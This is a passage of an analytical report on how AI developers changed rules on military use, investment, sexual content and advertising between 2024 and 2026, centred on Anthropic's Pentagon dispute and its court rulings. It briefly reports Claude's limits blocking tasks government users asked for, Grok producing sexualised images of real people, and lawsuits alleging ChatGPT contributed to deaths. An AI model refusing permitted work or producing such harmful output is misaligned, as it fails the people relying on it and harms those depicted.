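
Advertisers and fines did little financial damage to Meta, but AI developers had a customer, the US government, that could do them serious harm. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading American developers opened their models to armed forces and intelligence agencies that their rules had excluded. Their revenue was growing several-fold a year, so falling sales cannot explain the change. However, most of them spent more than they earned, and in 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with losing far more than its federal contracts.

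### From a ban to a set of exceptions

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned uses with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Its new policy told people not to use its products to harm themselves or others. It kept the ban on developing or using weapons but dropped the reference to the military. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that were easier to apply. The following week, OpenAI executive Anna Makanju said at Davos that the company was building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon, and that people had taken the old ban to exclude work that many of them would support.

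The new wording allowed much more than cybersecurity, because armies also use software for logistics, planning and intelligence analysis, and on a narrow reading none of that is developing or using a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Meta's rules for Llama, a model it lets anyone download, ban military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older version of Llama without permission. The ban therefore restrained only the armies that respected it, which may have made Meta more willing to grant the exception.

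Anthropic made exceptions to its use policy by contract and later widened them. Its 2024 exception covered foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Date | Developer | Earlier rule | New rule |
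|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | No developing or using weapons; military use otherwise allowed |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One policy for all customers | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military or espionage use of Llama | The ban stays, but US defence agencies and contractors are exempt |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Exception for intelligence analysis | Pentagon may also use Claude for offensive cyber operations |

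Rivalry and politics explain these changes better than a slump or financial distress, neither of which fits the dates. OpenAI did need money, as it reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. But a contract capped at $200 million would have covered little more than a week of its spending at that rate. Meta gave Llama away and earned nothing directly from the exemption. Rivalry and politics also better explain Google's deletion of its weapons pledge in February 2025.

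### Gulf money and Chinese customers

In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. A year earlier, Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, although an Abu Dhabi company bought many of the shares.

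Amodei argued that Gulf investors had $100 billion or more to spend, and that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without some of it. He would have preferred that no AI company take the money, but others already had. He thought that if Anthropic alone refused, it would fall behind and the Gulf states would lose nothing. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because a government that controls the machines could use them for military power. He saw a minority stake with no say in the company as different.

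Critics called this hypocrisy, because Amodei had often warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to dominate democracies. A better objection, which Amodei raised himself in the message, was that a company hoping an investor will return for the next round has a reason to please that investor, even one without a vote. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing any that investors requested.

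Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion investment round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead its $30 billion round in February 2026. Neither fund is known to have obtained influence over what Anthropic sells or to whom, though such influence would be hard to see from outside.

Amodei argued that a competitor would take the money anyway, as an internet carrier might have argued in the slump of 2001. But Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year when he made the argument. The pressure came from the cost of the computers the company expected to need, which falls under the fourth source of revenue pressure, heavy spending in a boom.

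In September 2025, the same week as the $13 billion round, Anthropic gave up some revenue by barring any customer more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in countries such as China, wherever the customer operates. It had never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said Chinese law could compel such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

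An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was then earning about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would be 4% to 6% of its revenue. NSO reportedly gave up customers who had brought in about 30% of its revenue, and was insolvent within a few years. Anthropic could easily afford its refusal because it had just raised more than 40 times the expected loss. The refusal also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese rivals to train their models on Claude's answers. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a refusal were expensive.

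### All lawful uses

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company to support top-secret work after 18 months of checks. Throughout this period, Anthropic's rules for military customers banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills targets without a person deciding.

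In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

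Amodei refused autonomous weapons on practical grounds. He wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. In a public statement he said that such weapons might one day be vital to defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, a ban limited to unlawful surveillance would still let it use AI to assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

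Anthropic's surveillance ban protected only Americans, and the contract allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Defenders of sales to elected governments point out that voters in a democracy can at least try to change how their own government watches them. The ban therefore covered the people who already had that remedy.

Anthropic could not have enforced either ban by technical means. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the requests, and it could not change or switch off a model after handing it over. It would probably have learned of a violation from a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Its main options then would have been to complain, sue or withhold the next model.

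Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

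Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The government had reserved the supply chain label for suppliers that might sabotage its systems, typically foreign ones. On 3 March Hegseth formally applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

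The Pentagon contract paid Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the $14 billion annual rate that its revenue had reached in February. The order to contractors was a much greater danger to the company. Taken literally, it would have applied to Amazon and Google, which run Claude in their data centres and sell to the military. Nobody tested that reading, because a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March.

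Anthropic forecast in court that the full set of measures would cut its income from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 worried business customers had contacted it. One partner, with a contract worth millions a year, had replaced Claude with a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

These figures are mostly predictions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's stronger claim that the label had already cost it billions in lost business. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that in April the appeals judges in Washington had called the extent of the harm "not fully clear". The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Lin replied that her order had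 held off the damage. Whatever it had lost, Anthropic was far from financial distress when its shares went on sale in November. The label was still in force under one of the two laws, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day, the Associated Press reported.

Refusing also brought in some business. On the weekend after the deadline Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

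### A private veto

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that its terms would limit the department beyond what the law required. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of the bans, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

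Anthropic described the first incident as an offer of flexibility and the second as a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Even so, a commander who hears that a supplier asked about a mission might reasonably wonder what the supplier will do next time.

Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, stated the government's principle more clearly than the memorandum did. He argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included retired officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting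 in a personal capacity.

Amodei largely accepted that principle. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer is the best answer to Thayer, because a supplier that helps its customer leave has no veto. Anthropic disputed whether the government could punish the company for declining, when the government could have bought from another supplier.

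### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or subvert a system | The same kinds of harm, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
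| Why the Pentagon acted | Chiefly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Against the label | For the label, by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused the law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this, since it had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April agencies began working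 with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that can find security flaws in software.

Lin struck down the label under the older law and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good motives or bad, and "deny" to mean declining to grant. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation to deny a function by training it to refuse certain tasks.

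Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that it shapes each new version of Claude and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever. According to the summary of the opinion in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem.

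Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that the law does not reach a contractor openly enforcing its contract terms. Katsas's definition seems too broad, because nearly every software company decides what its product will refuse to do. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security threat.

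Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the courts do conflict over motive. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearances, and the threat came only after it refused the clause. Those facts support Katsas, while the insults about "virtue-signaling" and "Leftwing nut jobs" support Lin. The email of 4 March is evidence against a real fear of sabotage, but it is also what one would expect if the label was meant to win better terms in an ongoing negotiation.

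If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. But the government's lawyers told her that the department would have judged the risk the same even if Anthropic had made no public statements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court acts, Claude remains barred from the department's systems, including those that contractors supply.

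### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the deadline. Under the text it published, the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or the department's own policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances.

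Department policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI's limit therefore changes whenever the department changes its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have changed only if both sides agreed. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. That is too harsh on the cloud arrangement, because a developer that runs the model itself can see and block some uses, which Anthropic could not.

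After protests from users and its own staff, OpenAI revised the agreement within days. Under the new terms, the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the National Security Agency and similar bodies would need a separate contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original announcement had looked opportunistic. After signing, OpenAI had obtained something close to one of Anthropic's two limits, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the department calls incidental.

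Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. The Information reported that Google agreed in April to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The contract stated that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. In 2018, by contrast, Google had given up a much smaller drone contract.

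| Developer | Lawful military uses | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | Most | Banned by contract | Banned by contract |
| OpenAI | All | No intentional domestic surveillance | Barred where law or department policy requires human control |
| Google (as reported) | All | Described as not intended | Described as not intended without human oversight |
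| xAI (as reported) | All | No separate limit known | No separate limit known |

### A threat compared with a recession

None of the four developers was short of customers when it made these decisions. A large enough threat might still have affected Anthropic the way a recession would, by making each refusal more expensive.

In the earlier arithmetic, a sound company with a 10% chance of a scandal refuses a payment if the scandal would cost more than ten times as much. It would therefore refuse a contract worth $100 million a year if the scandal would cost more than $1 billion. If refusing would also lose it $3 billion in business with other customers, one possible meaning of "multiple billions", the amount at stake rises to $3.1 billion, and refusing makes sense only if the scandal would cost more than $31 billion. A recession is very unlikely to raise the cost of a single refusal that much.

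The two pressures also differ in what a company can do about them. A recession cuts sales whatever a company's policies are, and no single concession brings the customers back. Hegseth named the clause he wanted removed and set a deadline, so Anthropic knew which concession would end the threat. A court could also block the threat, and Anthropic had the money to sue. A company close to failure might not have survived the four weeks before Lin's first order.

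Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in the autumn of 2025, when it risked losing only a place on one platform and a contract worth at most about 2% of its revenue. It kept the remaining two restrictions when it risked losing billions. Ordinary competition for a prestigious customer therefore led it to concede more than the ultimatum did. However, the negotiations continued until at least 4 March, and Michael wrote that the two sides were close after he had read Anthropic's latest draft, so it is uncertain how much more the company would have conceded if the deal had gone ahead.

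The threat cannot explain most of what the rivals accepted either. On 24 February, before he had punished anyone, Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI and Google signed afterwards, and fear of the same treatment may have affected their terms, but they also had the chance to take a competitor's place.

Revenue pressure could matter more from now on. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer that has never sold to the Pentagon can still decline without losing much, but by the middle of 2026 most of the leading American developers had models running in military systems or in military contractors' products, and so had much more to lose by refusing a new demand.

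## Advertising and sexual content in chatbots, 2023 to 2026

AI developers can earn extra money from sexual conversation or advertisements in consumer chatbots, and they have changed their minds about both. Replika, a companion app, dropped erotic content in 2023 and then restored it for some users. xAI built sexual features into Grok in 2025. OpenAI promised erotic conversation for adults in October 2025 but shelved it five months later. It did bring advertising into ChatGPT, and revised its advertising rules seven times in eight months. Its revenue then stopped growing in the autumn of 2026.

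### Replika's paying partners

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets people design an AI companion and talk to it. Users could have the companion as a friend for free, or pay $69.99 a year to have it as a romantic partner. Many subscribers used it for erotic role-play by text. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had two million users, of whom 250,000 paid. At the yearly price, those subscriptions would bring in about $17.5 million a year.

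In early February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. It said the app had no real age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile adults, and it threatened a fine of up to €20 million. Within days, the app's companions began turning down sexual advances everywhere, not only in Italy. The order probably explains much of the change, because the maximum fine exceeded a year of subscription revenue.

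Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the company had never promised adult content. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, said Luka had emphasized such content after seeing that it sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this, but acknowledged that Luka had briefly advertised risqué pictures.

Users grieved as if a partner had died or changed personality overnight, and moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide helplines. In late March Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could have the old version back. She wrote that she wanted to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were." People who joined later got the filtered version.

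The compromise kept the customers most likely to cancel and limited the company's risk from new ones. The number who had cancelled is not known. Unlike the targets of spyware, Replika's unhappy users could stop paying, but they used that power to get a restriction lifted. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, roughly a third of the subscription income estimated above.

### Companions and "spicy" images at xAI

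xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned in the middle of 2025, according to Bloomberg, when it added features that its larger rivals refused to offer. In July it introduced companions for paying subscribers. The best known, Ani, is an anime-style character who flirts and strips to her underwear as the user wins her affection. An image and video generator with a "spicy" setting followed in August. A reporter for The Verge found that it made a topless video of the singer Taylor Swift without any request for nudity.

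The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had relaxed its controls on sexual material to make Grok more popular, and that Elon Musk had pressed staff to increase the time people spent using it. If the report is correct, xAI valued users' attention at least as much as their subscriptions.

Grok's sexualised images of real women and children, which spread from late December 2025, broke xAI's own terms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned making unlawful images into a "premium service".

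Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Musk said it would still allow some nudity of imaginary adults. Governments had taken about three weeks to secure a limit that xAI's terms already promised, and they secured it only for pictures of real people.

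On 6 January, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought.

### OpenAI promises an adult mode

OpenAI's Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for verified adults, on the principle of "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

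OpenAI's advisers on well-being had already unanimously opposed the plan. They feared that sexual conversation would deepen unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and one warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In the week it shelved the feature, OpenAI listed those suits in a document for investors as among the main risks to its business.

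The age check was also a problem. OpenAI planned to estimate age from how a person used ChatGPT instead of asking everyone for identification. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, it would have treated 12 million of them as adults. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may be a different measure. Making the system stricter without making it more accurate would have locked out more adults, who would then have had to prove their age or lose access.

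Training the model was also harder than engineers had expected. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on data that contained it, the models produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

### Why a company losing billions gave this up

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. A rough calculation supports their doubts. If the adult mode had attracted a million new subscribers at $20 a month, they would have paid $240 million a year. That is about half a percent of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

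The possible losses were far larger. The Decoder put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a scandal that lowered it by 1% would have cost shareholders $7.3 billion, or 30 years of that income. OpenAI was also trying to win business customers, who may not want a supplier known for erotica. Yahoo had faced a similar problem with its advertisers in 2001.

A company can lose billions without being close to failing, and OpenAI's owners still had a great deal to lose. The company's losses made it more careful in this case because it needed new money from the investors who were objecting.

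OpenAI also had better uses for its staff and computers. Two days before the report about adult mode, it had announced it was ending Sora, a video generator that used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. Shelving adult mode therefore probably cost OpenAI little, so the decision is poor evidence of how the company would treat a lucrative product that its advisers opposed.

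xAI was also losing billions and made the opposite choice, so losses alone cannot explain either decision. The Next Web suggests that lawsuits, investors and staff had begun to work as a corrective at OpenAI. The advisers' unanimous vote had not been enough to do it, and the investors' objections may have been decisive.

In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still refused requests for adult content. On 18 August OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with tighter limits on explicit sexual content, violence and self-harm. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called this an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot safer for adults too and profits from not doing so. Adults may reasonably want things that a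 company should keep from children, so the argument does not apply to every limit, but it raises a fair question about features that encourage overuse.

### Advertisements arrive

Altman said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements for American adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the test as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing.

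In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and that it would never sell users' data to them. It also promised to put "user trust and user experience over revenue". These promises cover how OpenAI treats its users but do not specify which advertisers it will accept.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. It matched them to the subject of a conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertising. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not show advertisements to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and that advertisements would not be eligible to appear "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics."

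### Seven revisions

OpenAI published its detailed rules in March and has logged changes to them since. The table is based on that log and the wording in force since 20 November, both in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026).

| Version | Month in 2026 | What OpenAI permitted or changed | What stayed banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March | First published rules, mainly for consumer goods, local services, travel and education | Advertisements beside medical, legal or financial advice |
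| 1.1 | April | Ended the automatic ban on advertisements beside such advice | Advertisements in sensitive conversations |
| 1.2 | May | Explained how it reviews advertisements and handles violations | No change to the categories |
| 1.3 | July | Added rules for advertisers and specified which health and financial products could qualify, and where | Most health and financial advertising outside the US |
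| 1.4 | August | Clarified that platforms with housing or job listings may advertise | Advertisements for a particular home or job |
| 1.5 | August | Allowed licensed American professionals to advertise legal services | Legal services outside the US |
| 1.6 | September | Clarified its right to refuse advertisements that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | No category opened |
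| 1.7 | November | Gave more detail on placement and on who may advertise | No category opened |

OpenAI still bans political advertisements and advertisements for dating apps, sexual services, alcohol, tobacco, gambling, cannabis and other recreational drugs. Its log shows no relaxation of these bans. Even approved health advertisers cannot promote sexual health services, and approved lenders cannot advertise debt settlement or credit repair.

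Published accounts disagree about whether lawyers can advertise in ChatGPT because OpenAI changed the rule in mid-August. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes the rules as updated on 10 August, when OpenAI still barred advertisements for legal advice. Since version 1.5 of the policy, issued later that month, licensed professionals in the United States have been able to advertise legal services, including immigration and personal injury work. OpenAI may ask for proof of a licence, and its summary of the policy mentions approval in advance.

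The April revision loosened the rules on ad placement the most. OpenAI called it "a more precise approach", which is arguably fair, since asking about tax software is different from asking for help in a personal crisis. But the revision also ended a restriction that the company had announced only two months earlier.

OpenAI has not revised its February announcement, which can be read as a promise to keep advertisements away from health topics. On its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company now makes the narrower promise that they will not appear near "personal health". Under this wording, an advertisement might appear beside a question about which blood pressure monitor to buy, but should not appear when someone describes their own heart disease.

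Advertisements now commonly appear beside health questions in ChatGPT. SE Ranking, a software company that sells a tool for tracking such advertisements, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States. Its report, which Search Engine Journal examined, found advertisements on 26% of all the prompts and on 29% of those it classed as healthcare. The prompts were shopping questions, so the result does not show that OpenAI broke its rule on personal conversations.

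### How much advertising, and who checks it

OpenAI reviews advertisers, advertisements and the pages they link to mostly with software, and sends some cases to people. It says it "may" verify an advertiser's identity. It does not publish the level of certainty its software must reach before an advertiser is banned, a threshold that was important in Meta's case. Its policy page does not list how many advertisements the company has rejected. OpenAI's rules are stricter than Meta's in several categories, but outsiders cannot compare how the two companies enforce them.

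OpenAI had 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies* (Sheena, 2026) reported an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that American users saw 105% more advertisements per hour in late July than in April. OpenAI's policy does not limit how many advertisements a person sees, so this increase did not require a rule change.

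An OpenAI privacy policy dated 30 April stated for the first time that the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners to target advertisements elsewhere, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). This need not break OpenAI's promise never to sell data to advertisers, because sharing data is different from selling it, but few people who had read only the January principles would have expected it.

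PPC Land also reported that OpenAI had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August. If that rate had climbed steadily from zero in February, advertisers had paid less than $300 million by then, and OpenAI would have needed an average rate of more than $6 billion a year for the rest of 2026 to reach the target. Being that far behind gives OpenAI a reason to admit more kinds of advertisers, and the gambling, alcohol and dating businesses it turns away spend heavily on advertising.

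### Sales stop growing

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's income over a year, so it is a looser measure than audited sales. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, contrasts the flat revenue with growth of 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders said that customers had not increased their spending.

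OpenAI's revenue growth was reportedly stagnating, partly because its latest model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Rivals were also taking business. Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's in the second quarter, and a new Google model had sold well since late November. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

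OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. Landymore reports that its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. A person familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the expected rate of $45 billion a year. OpenAI's spending put it under revenue pressure, but its finances were much stronger than those of NSO in 2021, when NSO had to borrow to pay its staff.

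Investors in the rest of the industry were losing confidence too. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI's figures do not explain all of the drop.

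Falling share prices can put the same pressure as falling sales on a company that depends on investors' money. Share prices also fell unevenly, and Anthropic's shares were still trading 45% above their offer price.

### A memo about revenue

On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to money that arrives later, Bloomberg reported. He wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, instead of pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, and should plan six months ahead rather than two years. Neely (2026) reports in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* that Brockman also said OpenAI would sometimes build first for people and companies who could pay.

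Discounting alone would do little to change how the company treats a risky customer. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a scandal that costs $100 million two years from now still counts as about $83 million. Planning only six months ahead could matter more, because a team may then leave that scandal out altogether. It is unknown whether staff will read the memo that way. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" and said that OpenAI would keep making some long-term bets, such as drug development.

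### Rules since September

OpenAI is not known to have loosened any rule on advertising or sexual content since its sales stalled. It has revised its advertising rules twice since the start of September without opening any new category, and it has not brought back the adult mode. It clearly loosened its rules twice before that, for advertisements beside professional advice in April and for lawyers in August, both times while revenue was growing quickly. The timing fits a company spending heavily in a boom better than one reacting to a slump.

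The log is OpenAI's own account of its changes, though, and it describes the April loosening as "more precise". The November revision, which OpenAI calls a clarification, states that a passing mention of a barred subject does not necessarily keep advertisements out of a conversation. That could describe existing practice or be a small relaxation.

The amount of advertising has grown since September. On 5 October OpenAI introduced a picture format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which it is testing while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. Later that month it expanded advertising to 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). If this growth weakens enforcement, it will not be visible in the published rules.

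OpenAI's strictest decision of the autumn was to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, in its words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This was just before its revenue went flat, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do now. Anthropic did relax a rule in October, when it ended its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, a month before raising $81 billion from the public.

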